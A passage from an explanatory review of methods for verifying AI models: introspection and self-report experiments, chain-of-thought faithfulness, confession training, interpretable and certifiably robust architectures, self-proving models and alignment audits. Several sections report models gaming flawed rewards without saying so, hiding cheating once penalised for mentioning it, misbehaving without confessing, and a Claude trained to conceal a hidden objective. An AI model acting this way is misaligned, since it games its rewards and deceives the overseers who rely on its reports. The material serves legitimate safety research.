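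This is good evidence against the lightweight definition, but it is a weak test of what models can know about themselves. The software applies the temperature after the network has scored the possible tokens, so the network could detect the setting only indirectly, for example from tokens in the text that it had scored as unlikely.

### Predicting one's own answers

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) asked models what they would do in hypothetical situations. For example, a model was given the unfinished sentence "Near the summits of Mount" and had to give the second letter of its own continuation without writing the continuation first. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 30,000 such questions with correct answers, and trained a second model on the same facts about the first. If self-prediction depends only on patterns in the examples, the second model should predict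 the first model's behavior as well as the first model does.

| Behaviour to predict | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B's short answers | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o's short answers | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama) |
| Whether a user's hints or doubts will change Llama's answer | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |

More examples didn't close the gap for short answers, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at around 35%. The researchers also changed the self-predicting GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without including any questions about itself. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so it wasn't just repeating memorised facts about how it used to behave.

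Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. In the example, some layers would work out that the next word is "Fuji", and later layers would extract the "u". This would explain why the models couldn't predict features of longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write, since they can't simulate a whole story within the computation for one token.

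If this explanation is right, the result is less useful for verification than it first appears. Anyone who can query the model can give it the unfinished sentence and read the continuation, which takes about as much effort as asking for a prediction and always gives the right answer. The models predict their own behaviour better than an outsider who has only past examples, but not better than one who can run the model. When the behaviour was giving in to a user's pressure, the closest to a real safety concern, they had no advantage even over the outsider with only past examples.

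### Reporting learned preferences

A report on *why* a model chose something would be more valuable, because running the model again doesn't reveal its reasons. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini, on 5,000 choices made by 100 imaginary characters. One character, Macbeth, chose between pairs of flats that differed in five ways, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each character had a random weight $w_i$ between −100 and 100 for each attribute, and always chose the option with the higher total

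$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3 + w_4x_4 + w_5x_5,$$

where $x_i$ is the option's score on attribute $i$. The weights never appeared in the training data, so the models had to pick them up from the choices. Common sense was no help, because Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

The researchers then had the models choose between new pairs and calculated which weights best explained those choices. In separate conversations, they asked the models how much weight they gave each attribute. The correlation between the reported and calculated weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model (1 would mean they rose and fell exactly together). For the original models, which hadn't seen the characters' choices, it was 0.10 and −0.01.

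Training on correct reports for half the characters raised the correlation for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. It also helped with characters who had never appeared in training, for whom the models relied on their existing ideas about, say, which cereal Jean Valjean would buy. GPT-4o's correlation for these characters rose from 0.46 to 0.71. People reach about 0.80 at best in similar studies. But even a correlation of 0.75 leaves about 44% of the variation in the actual weights unexplained, and an outside model could probably guess some of Jean Valjean's preferences too.

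Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models were introspecting. Fine-tuning on the choices may also have taught the models a description of those choices, which they could repeat without using the process that makes the decisions. If that process later changed, the description could be out of date. A more direct test is to change an internal state and see whether the report changes with it.

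### Injecting a thought

In experiments first published in 2025, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, ran this test by a method called concept injection. To find a direction for "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations on the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then added the result to the residual stream while the model answered a question about its own state:

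$$v_{\text{bread}} = h(\text{bread}) - \bar h, \qquad h \;\to\; h + \alpha\, v_{\text{bread}}.$$

The model was told that a researcher might inject thoughts on some trials, and was asked whether it detected one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. It made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection, but that is too few trials to rule out a true rate of up to 3%.

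Lindsey tested two less interesting explanations. The injections might have made the model more likely to answer yes to any question, but they didn't make it say yes more often to unrelated questions that it normally answered with no. The model might also have claimed a detection as a way to start talking about the concept. When the prompt gave it another way to bring up the concept, it still succeeded on 18% of trials.

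In most trials, the model did not report detecting the injected concept. After "ocean" was injected, it denied detecting anything and then added that the ocean was calm. It also needed the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested it had detected the concept. Even successful reports contained details that nobody could check, such as how the thought felt.

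Another of Lindsey's experiments shows how someone with white-box access could make a model misreport its intentions. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's answer where it made no sense, and the model later described it as an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the direction for "bread" into the activations before that point, the model described the word as intentional. This report depended on an internal state, as a good report should, but the state was one Lindsey had planted.

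### Tampering, or just something odd?

Noticing an injection and identifying it are separate abilities. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that models detect that something is wrong without having access to which concept was injected. Singh and colleagues question whether models detect injections at all. In Lindsey's experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" were true on exactly the same trials, so the results can't show which of these the model was detecting.

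Singh's team therefore added trials that used a strange prompt instead of an injection. The prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. Two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, reproduced Lindsey's results, but they also often reported an injection after the strange prompt. Since "injection" may have been the closest available answer, the researchers then let the models choose between an injection, a manipulation through the prompt, and neither. Llama did little better than chance and favoured "injection", while Qwen favoured "neither". Outsiders can't alter the activations of Lindsey's Claude models, so Singh's team couldn't test them, and those models might do better.

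They found a more basic flaw in two other experiments, in which researchers had labelled texts according to a model's own activations and asked the model to work out the labels from examples. Simple classifiers did at least as well as the models, even though they received only the initial representations of the words, before any layer had processed them. Success therefore did not require access to the activations, although it had seemed to.

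In one of these experiments, the labels depended on how strongly a model favored a fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, when the prompt contained evidence for Rome. A classifier given only the words "France" and "Rome" chose the correct label out of three 50% of the time, compared with 46% for Llama 3 70B itself. In the other experiment, Singh's team replaced the labels with others that could be computed from the activations but were unrelated to the meaning of the texts. The models' accuracy fell almost to what they would have scored by always choosing the more common label.

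*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) applied similar reasoning to an experiment in which models had appeared to control their own activations. Those models could have succeeded just by writing sentences that suited the target. Aoki's team made models write the same sentence 50 times. The models had to raise a score that was calculated from their activations and shown to them after each sentence. None of the four models showed reliable control. This is mildly reassuring for architectural methods, because a model that could control its activations might be able to evade detection by a probe. But Lindsey found that models can strengthen their representation of aquariums while writing an unrelated sentence if the prompt tells them to think about aquariums. The models in the scoring experiment may have failed because they couldn't infer what the score measured.

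### How a report comes about

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces the computation that leads to a report in Gemma 3 27B. By default, a group of "gate" features makes the model answer that it detects nothing. When a concept is injected, features in earlier layers respond and suppress the gates. Largely different features, in later layers, produce the concept's name, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's argument.

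Macar's team tested pairs of easily detected concepts by injecting the difference between the two. For 23% of the pairs, the model detected the injection in both directions. The injections therefore do more than push the model towards "yes", because reversing such a push would move it towards "no".

The circuit develops only after the model has learned to predict text. Before Gemma was trained as an assistant, it reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In OLMo, a model whose developers publish its intermediate versions, the ability to detect injections first appeared at the stage that trains the model to prefer one answer over another.

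Some of this later training also seems to hide the ability. When the researchers removed the direction that controls refusals, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The original lack of false alarms may therefore partly reflect a trained habit of denying inner states, and a model's statement that it detects nothing is weak evidence that nothing is there.

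Zou, Sun and colleagues (September 2026) reported a stricter experiment in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. A model reads ten labelled words. The researchers either inject a concept at one of them or change nothing, and the model has to answer with that word's label or "none". They score only the first token of the answer, so the model can't infer the injection from its own writing. Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B identified the right position in 54%, 44% and 66% of injected trials respectively, compared with 10% for random guessing.

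Two small groups of attention heads, gate heads and router heads, had different roles. When Zou's team replaced the outputs of 32 gate heads with those they would have had without an injection, the model answered "none" much more often. One or two router heads in a later layer influenced which position it named. The team also combined gate outputs from an injection at one position with router outputs from an injection at another. The models named the router's position in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate's position in 3% to 5%.

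The gate heads also help explain why models report some concepts better than others. Concepts that models located well changed the attention keys (the signals that a head searches) only 8% to 22% more than other concepts did, but the gate heads' searches picked up those changes 20% to 80% more strongly. A large internal change can therefore go unreported if these heads aren't sensitive to it.

Zou and colleagues argue that the models aren't merely detecting anomalies. When the researchers injected random directions of the same size, the models almost never identified the position, and they reported a change no more often than when nothing was injected. The models therefore weren't just responding to the size of the disturbance, but they could still have been detecting out-of-place meaning, since most random directions may have little effect on the network. The comparison also favoured the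 concepts, because the researchers kept the 300 that worked best but didn't select among the random directions.

In two of the three models, the injection came right after the first layer and was five or six times the size of the original activation. That is more like corrupting a word in the input than altering a thought. Zou's team found that the models couldn't find the position when an ordinary word replaced the original, but an ordinary word is much less strange than an activation several times the usual size.

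The reports also depended on irrelevant details. When there was no injection, Llama correctly answered "none" 97% of the time if the labels were letters in order, but only 13% if they were shuffled digits. The study provides good evidence that internal changes can cause reports through identifiable parts of a model, but not that the reports are reliable or that the model represents its own representations. It also suggests that once researchers know which heads control whether the model reports a change, they can monitor those heads directly instead of relying on the reports.

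### Written reasoning

Current models usually write out their reasoning before answering, and developers monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this reasoning reveals what influenced an answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a user's suggestion. If adding the hint changed the answer to the suggested one, the hint had almost certainly influenced the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. The researchers also trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most of the settings their reasoning mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases.

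A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down. But in 2025 the evaluation group METR found that when a hint was complicated enough to need working out, the written reasoning nearly always revealed that the model had used it. So written reasoning seems to be most informative when the model needs it to reach the answer. For example, a model that has to do a long multiplication in writing will show most of the steps, but it can agree with a user's opinion without writing down why.

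Training can weaken this kind of evidence. In another 2025 experiment, OpenAI researchers penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat, and the model learned to keep cheating without mentioning it.

### Trained confessions

In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described a way to reward models for honesty separately from their other work. After answering, the model writes a confession that lists any instructions it broke and any shortcuts it took. A grader scores the confession only for honesty, and this score is kept separate from the reward for the original answer. As long as the two are independent, admitting misconduct doesn't reduce the model's reward.

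The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and gave it tasks designed to provoke misconduct. On average, it misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those in which it behaved well, so if it misbehaved in a fifth of all cases, it would have failed to confess 22% of its misconduct.

The grader can reward an honest confession only if it can detect what the model did. For misconduct that the grader can't detect, developers have to hope that the training to confess generalises. A model may also fail to confess because it hasn't detected its own mistake, and rewarding honesty can't fix that.

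### Can a model predict that it will do the opposite?

One argument for a limit in principle resembles Turing's proof about the halting problem. Suppose someone tells a model to announce whether its next answer will be yes or no, and then to give the opposite answer. If the model follows the instructions, its prediction will be wrong whether it predicts yes or no, and better introspection or more computing power can't change that.

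A model that must do the opposite of whatever it predicts can't correctly predict its own answer, but this shows little about self-knowledge. The prediction fails because the answer depends on it, and an outsider's prediction would fail too if the model heard it first and did the opposite. The model can still describe its procedure perfectly by saying that it does the opposite of whatever it announces. It could also predict its answer correctly if it didn't have to contradict the prediction.

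Even a system that reacts to its own prediction can sometimes be right if the prediction is a probability. Suppose the model announces a probability $p$ of answering yes, and then answers yes with probability $1-p$. The announcement is exactly right if

$$p = 1 - p, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \tfrac12.$$

More generally, an accurate announcement exists whenever the actual probability changes continuously with the announced one. The economist Herbert Simon used this reasoning in 1954 to show that a published election forecast can be correct even if it influences voters. The paradox also doesn't affect most questions a verifier would ask, such as whether the model used a hint, because they are about something that has already happened.

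### Why honesty needs an outside check

If someone asks a model whether it is honest, an honest model will say yes, and so will a competent liar. Let $r$ be any report the model might give. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{honest}\mid r)}{P(\text{dishonest}\mid r)} = \frac{P(r\mid\text{honest})}{P(r\mid\text{dishonest})}\times\frac{P(\text{honest})}{P(\text{dishonest})}.$$

If a dishonest model would give the report with the same probability as an honest one, the first fraction on the right is 1, so the report doesn't change the odds. A longer report doesn't help if the dishonest model is just as likely to give it. A report alone therefore can't show that the model is honest, and a verifier needs other evidence that a dishonest model would find harder to fake.

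Self-reports can still be useful. If a model reports that it cheated and identifies the line of code where it did so, a programmer can check in a minute what might have taken a day to find. A denial gives the programmer no such line to check.

Verifiers can also compare a random sample of reports with an independent record. If all 300 reports in a sample are true, the share of false ones is probably below about 1%. But this holds only for reports of the same kind, and only if the model couldn't tell which ones would be checked. If the independent record covers only preferences about flats, the check gives no assurance about reports of hidden plans.

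### Training models to explain themselves

In *Introspective Interpretability*, Belinda Li of MIT argues that developers should train models to report accurately on their own workings. In Li's example, a medical model diagnoses acid reflux, and a user asks what the diagnosis was based on. If the user's suggestion influenced the model, an accurate answer would include that. Ordinary users could ask such questions in the same conversation, without learning to use interpretability tools.

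Li also expects models to need less training than outside explainers, such as the natural language autoencoders described earlier. An outside explainer has to learn to interpret activations, while the model already uses them in its own computation. In early experiments by Li's team, models explained three aspects of their own computation better than other models could, and the advantage was largest with few training examples.

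Li wants a model's behaviour and its explanations of that behaviour to change together. If developers train a model to stop deferring to users, its explanations should change to match. If they train it to say that it ignores users' suggestions, it should start ignoring them. Such a model would be easier to verify because training would favour mechanisms that the model can describe, though nobody has shown that this works broadly.

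There is good evidence, including the gains that Plunkett and colleagues found, that training improves some reports. Macar's team trained a single vector and added it to Gemma's activations. This raised the model's detection rate by 75 percentage points for concepts not used in the training, without increasing false alarms. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that learned to name briefly injected concepts that were not used in its training.

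Li acknowledges that teaching a model to explain itself can change its behaviour, so the explanations it was trained on may no longer be correct. Many training examples are also too easy. In "Paris is the capital of", anyone can guess that "Paris" influences the next word more than "the" does, so a model can learn to give the right explanation without using any information about its own computation.

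The supply of correct answers is a bigger constraint for verification. Researchers have to know what a model did before they can train it to report what it did, so any errors and gaps in their method of finding out carry over into the training. They still have no correct answers for intentions that a model developed on its own.

The case for introspection training therefore depends on whether accuracy about harmless facts, such as Macbeth's preferences about ceilings, carries over to facts that a model has been rewarded for hiding. A model gains nothing by misreporting the harmless facts. Lindsey also warns that better introspection could make models better at deception, since a model that can detect more of its own states may also be better able to identify what to conceal.

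## Can networks be built so that they are easier to check?

Developers can make some checks easier by giving a network parts that people can read, limiting what it can compute, training it to be easier for a verifier to analyze, or requiring it to prove its answers. Each approach usually lowers accuracy, takes more computing power or narrows the range of tasks the network can do.

### Networks with few connections

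Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which almost every weight is zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, leaving about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't easily share a concept with many other neurons, so sparsity pushes the model to keep each concept in one place.

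The models learned from Python code. The researchers gave them 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it while the rest of the model stayed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary "dense" models that predicted text equally well. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string.

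Understanding a circuit this well can help researchers predict a model's mistakes. Another circuit determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. It marks each opening bracket and averages the marks over the text so far, so the average falls as a list gets longer. Two brackets in 40 tokens would give an average of 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10 tokens. The researchers therefore expected the model to mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it did. Long nested lists also caused this error in dense models of similar ability.

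These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match leading models. They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a problem Barez and colleagues still listed as a challenge in late 2026. Leading models have many thousands of times more weights.

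A milder restriction may scale better. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model that keeps only the most active neurons in each MLP (eight in the main version). Most of its neurons have a single recognisable role. Making the layers moderately wider can offset the loss in performance from extreme sparsity.

### Concepts and sums

The largest recent model designed to be readable is a relative of the concept bottleneck. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) describes a language model with 8 billion parameters that splits its internal representation into three parts: about 33,000 concepts that the developers specified, about 100,000 that the model discovered during training, and a residual for everything else. Each concept adds a fixed multiple of its activity to the score of every possible token, so anyone can calculate its exact contribution. The model had a higher average score on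 seven benchmarks than Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023, and used less training compute. Making a model readable therefore doesn't have to make it much less capable at this scale, although this one is far behind the best models of 2026.

Additive models are more restrictive. A neural additive model gives each input its own small network and adds up the results:

$$f(x) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n).$$

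Suppose such a model approves a loan if the score is at least 0, and an applicant scores 3. Within some range of changes, changing the income could lower the score by up to 4, changing the debt by up to 2, and changing the other inputs by up to 0.8 in total. Keeping the income fixed guarantees approval, because changes to everything else can lower the score by at most 2.8. In an ordinary network, the effect of income could depend on the debt, so finding the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the decision can require checking every subset.

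*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) uses this structure to efficiently find the smallest set of inputs that explains a prediction. Its method uses a verifier to rank the inputs by how far each could lower the score, then searches the ranked list by repeatedly halving it. With 1,000 inputs, the search would take about ten checks after the ranking, instead of up to $2^{1000}$. On a breast cancer dataset, the method found explanations with 4 inputs on average in 36 seconds. An older method, which only guarantees that no single input can be dropped, took over ten minutes and returned about 16 inputs.

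However, an additive model can't compute some very simple functions. For any additive function of two inputs,

$$f(0,0) + f(1,1) = f(0,1) + f(1,0).$$

For XOR, which the earlier two-neuron network computed, the left side is 0 and the right side is 2. Language depends on such interactions all the time. For example, the effect of "not" depends on the words around it. Additive models are useful for tables of medical or financial data, but they can't replace a general language model.

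Some explanations are hard to compute even for additive models. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan (2025) found that the difficulty depends heavily on which inputs are allowed, and that writing a neural network in additive form makes only some kinds of explanation easier to compute.

### Does a readable structure settle the question?

A readable design does not by itself show what a model has learned, though people sometimes treat it as if it did. In a table with a billion rows, nobody may have read the row that matters, even if every row is readable.

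Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, measured how much of OpenAI's sparse model has a simple description. They set one weight at a time to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. If $L_0$ is the model's normal loss, $L_\varnothing$ its loss without the weight, and $L_f$ its loss with the weight restored under rule $f$, then

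$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}.$$

For example, if removing the weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010, and restoring it under the rule lowers the loss to 2.001, the recovery is 0.9. A rule passed if its recovery was at least 0.75, the opposite rule recovered at most 0.25, and the rule applied to no more than half the text.

In the sparse model, 15% of the sampled nonzero weights had a short description that reliably passed the test on new text, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, a dense model. For two models that differed mainly in sparsity, the figures were 9.6% for the sparser one and 1.5% for the other. Sparsity clearly helps, but even in a model built to be interpretable, most of the sampled nonzero weights had no short description that passed. Some of these weights have effects too small to measure, and others may serve several functions. Even a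 description that passes shows only when a weight matters, not what it does.

Steerling-8B leaves similar gaps. Guide Labs reports that over 84% of the contribution to each token's score comes through the concepts, but this figure combines the specified concepts with the discovered ones. About three quarters of the concepts are discovered, and someone still has to work out what they mean. The exact accounting also covers only the last step, from concepts to tokens. A network with billions of weights determines which concepts are active, and how it does this can be as obscure as in any other model. Removing the residual barely changed the scores on several benchmarks, but those benchmarks might not detect a rare, harmful behaviour that depends on the residual.

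Additive models have so few interactions that people often interpret them by plotting the curve for each input. Bassan and colleagues tested the reliability of this approach by replacing every call to the verifier with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. The verifier could confirm only 31% of the resulting explanations on one credit dataset and 25% on another. A curve can dip sharply between two samples, so even a single-variable graph can mislead someone who hasn't checked every point.

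### Keeping the reasoning in words

Developers also choose where a model does its intermediate reasoning. In an ordinary transformer, information can pass from one token's position to later positions, but only upwards through the layers. A result from the last layer can return to the first only if the model outputs it as a token. Therefore, a calculation with more successive steps than the model has layers must pass through the text.

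A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. In 2024, researchers at Meta trained a model called Coconut that could feed its final activations back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. Activations stored as 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold about 65,000 bits, but nobody can read them without interpretability tools.

When the reasoning stays in text, people can search a record of long calculations without those tools, and they can edit a step to see whether the answer changes. The design limits how much serial reasoning the model can do without writing anything, but the record may still be incomplete or unfaithful because the model can leave out what influenced it. Developers also give up whatever speed or ability the wider channel would have provided.

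### Systems that always stop

Rice's theorem rules out a test of behaviour that works for every program, but developers can choose systems that are easier to test. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) propose building AI from operations already proved to have the desired property, and making sure the whole system always stops.

A network built from parts that all have a certain property will also have it, provided that combining the parts preserves the property. For example, each layer of a feedforward network finishes after a fixed number of steps, so any finite stack of layers does too. An agent can lose this guarantee because it runs a model in a loop that might never end. Melo and colleagues restore it with a counter that forces the agent to stop after a set number of steps.

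A system with a step limit can still be general-purpose. Nobody can wait forever for an answer, so a generous limit excludes hardly any useful task. But because it excludes so little, it also gives a verifier little help. Melo and colleagues say that guaranteed halting makes a system's other properties decidable, which is true if its inputs also have a maximum length, but not in general. For example, a program that takes any even number above 2 and reports whether it is the sum of two primes will always stop, but proving that it never reports "no" would mean proving Goldbach's conjecture. Melo and colleagues also acknowledge that a decidable property may be infeasible to check.

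Restricting a network to verified operations would help more, but it works only for properties that still hold when those operations are combined. Honesty may not be one of them, because two true statements can mislead when a model puts them together.

Melo and colleagues also suggest filtering the output. A separate program, the judge, checks each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default, so the network itself can be as large and general as its developers like. This is easy for simple properties. For example, if an output should be a probability, the last step can force it to lie between 0 and 1.

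For a property such as "does not give harmful advice", the judge has the difficult task of deciding which advice is harmful, and Melo and colleagues recognise that defining the property is the main obstacle. If the judge is another neural network, someone has to verify that network instead. An agent can also cause harm through a series of outputs that are each acceptable alone. A judge that permits any payment of up to $100 would let an agent make a thousand such payments unless it also tracked the total.

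### Training for the verifier

Undecided neurons cause the most difficulty in verification, and training can reduce their number. Cutting them from 50 to 20 lowers the maximum number of combinations from about $10^{15}$ to about a million. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) reports that training neurons to stay either on or off for all allowed changes to the input made verification 4 to 13 times faster, on top of large gains from simpler changes such as encouraging small weights. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2024) reports that a similar method kept image classifiers verifiable even when the region of allowed changes grew.

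Certified training uses a verifier's calculations during training itself. Ordinary adversarial training searches for a small change that fools the network and trains the network to resist it. This gives a loss $L_{\text{attack}}$, which may be too optimistic because the search can miss a worse change. Certified training also calculates a loss $L_{\text{bound}}$ that no allowed change can exceed. One common recipe mixes the two:

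$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{bound}}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

A larger $\alpha$ makes the network easier to verify but usually less accurate. Interval arithmetic gives the loosest bounds, yet it works better in training than tighter methods, partly because its bounds change more smoothly as the weights change.

In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) improved on this by also training the verifiable network to imitate the internal activations of a network trained only against attacks. The table compares the two networks. The pixel limits are fractions of the full brightness range, and the last column covers the first 500 test images, with up to ten minutes of verification for each.

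| Images and pixel limit | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Against attacks only | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | For the verifier | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Against attacks only | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | For the verifier | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.8% |
| Small ImageNet pictures, 1/255 | Against attacks only | 40.3% | 25.3% | 0.0% |
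| Small ImageNet pictures, 1/255 | For the verifier | 28.2% | 17.9% | 5.6% |

Under the smallest limit on pixel changes in CIFAR-10 images, the network trained only against attacks resisted them on about 73% of the images, but the verifier could prove robustness for barely 1%. The network's true robustness could be almost anywhere between the two. For the verifiable network, the two figures are about six points apart. But its ordinary accuracy is about seven points lower, and about 23 points lower when each pixel can change four times as much.

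Certified training doesn't remove the need for a powerful verifier. Ladner and colleagues compare two CIFAR-10 classifiers trained by the same method, one wider than the other. The wider network was more accurate on ordinary pictures (85.4% against 83.5%), but α,β-CROWN proved robustness for fewer of them (60.3% against 66.0%). The verifier also timed out on 14% of the questions about the wider network, as mentioned earlier, compared with 6.6% for the narrower one. If the networks were robust in all the unsettled cases, the wider one would be more robust overall.

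These methods also need an exact specification to train towards, which developers have for pixel changes but not for honesty.

### Checking the answer instead of the model

Sometimes nobody needs to verify the network, because the answer can come with its own proof. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues trained a small transformer to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove that it was right. Suppose the numbers are 252 and 198 and the model answers 18. A checker can confirm that 18 divides both. To show that no larger number does, the model supplies two more numbers, 4 and −5, for which

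$$4 \times 252 - 5 \times 198 = 18.$$

Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must divide the left side, so it must divide 18 and can't be larger than 18. If the model had answered 9, no choice of numbers would have passed the check, because the left side is always a multiple of 18. This holds regardless of how the model works or what its goals are. Training affects only how often the model can prove a correct answer. When trained on worked examples of the intermediate steps, it did so about 96% of the time.

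Mathematicians now use the same idea on a large scale. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, about 45% of which came with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's November 2026 post *...and the proof is checked in Lean*. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, the kind of mistake a proof checker rejects.

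This works so well for theorems because the claim is exact, the proof contains all the evidence, and a valid proof stays valid. A person only has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper.

Much software has these advantages too. A model can write a program with a proof that it meets its specification, and developers can then run the program without the model. But the proof covers only what the specification mentions. A program might sort a list of patients correctly and also send it to a stranger, and a proof that the list is sorted wouldn't reveal this.

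Advice usually depends on facts that no proof can establish. Suppose a model recommends the 9:15 train to someone who has to reach the airport by 11. A program can confirm that the timetable allows this, but not that the train will run. The model can still list its assumptions separately from the parts that a program can check, so that a person knows which assumptions to look into.

### Guarantees about actions

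*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and others, proposes extending proofs from an AI's answers to its actions. The approach uses a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which states what effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in that world model, or at least that the probability of a violation is below some limit.

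This already works for small control systems like those in the verification competition. Equations that describe how each system moves serve as the world model, and a network labels each state as safe or not. The verifier has to prove that every state labelled safe, within fixed limits, obeys the safety rule and is followed by another state labelled safe. If it succeeds, a system that starts in a state labelled safe will obey the rule however long it runs. But the state of each of these systems consists of only two to six numbers.

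Most environments have no such equations. A controller for an insulin pump might come with a proof that blood sugar stays within safe limits, based on a model of how the body responds to food and insulin. If the patient starts taking a drug that the model leaves out, the proof still holds for the model but no longer applies to the patient. A world model for a general chatbot would be much harder to write, because it would have to predict how people react to what they read.

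Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to help write the world models, which people could then inspect. The models can include uncertainty, and a monitor can switch to a simpler, safer controller when observations contradict their predictions. This plan is reasonable for power grids or factories, where engineers already have good models and can define failure. But it requires a safe fallback, and sometimes, such as halfway through an operation, stopping may be as dangerous as continuing.

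Developers can avoid much of this difficulty by choosing to verify properties that depend on little outside the computer. To prove that a hospital's AI agent can't send records outside the hospital's computer network, they need an accurate model of the software and that network, but not of the patients. The agent can be an ordinary neural network that nobody understands, as long as all its messages have to pass through verified software.

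## Do audits find more by reading a model's internals or by questioning it?

Most AI models don't run behind software that can block every harmful action, so developers also investigate the models themselves before release. In an alignment audit, investigators look for hidden or unintended behaviour without knowing what they will find. They can question the model, test it in simulated situations, read its internals or search its training data. Real audits provide little evidence about which method works best, because when an audit finds nothing, nobody knows whether the model had any such behaviour.

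### Planting something to find

To measure how well audits work, researchers train a model to have a hidden objective and ask auditors to find it. The researchers know the right answer, so they can score each method. Human auditors can take the test only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI auditors can start fresh as often as needed.

A planted objective may be easier or harder to find than one that arose in ordinary training. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, point out that training on one narrow behaviour changes a small and readable part of a model's representations, while an objective that emerged by itself might be more spread out. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, note that a model with a planted habit doesn't need to reason about it in writing, whereas a model that worked out its own strategy might reveal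 that strategy in its written reasoning. Success rates on planted objectives can therefore help to rank methods, but they don't measure how often an audit would catch an objective that nobody planted.

### Four teams and one secret

The best-known auditing game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a version of Claude on invented documents about 52 flaws in reward models, the networks that score answers during training in place of human raters. One such flaw was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained Claude to exploit most of these flaws and to hide that it was doing so. The auditors had to find the single objective behind these behaviors, which was to get high scores from reward models whether or not users benefited.

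Three of the four teams had the model's weights and samples of its training data, while the fourth could only query it. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that the first three teams found the model's hidden objective and the fourth failed despite extensive efforts. Sparse autoencoders helped by revealing features connected with the objective. Making the model write the user's next message instead of its own answer also worked. The model had learned to conceal the objective only when writing as the assistant, and the user messages it wrote sometimes revealed it.

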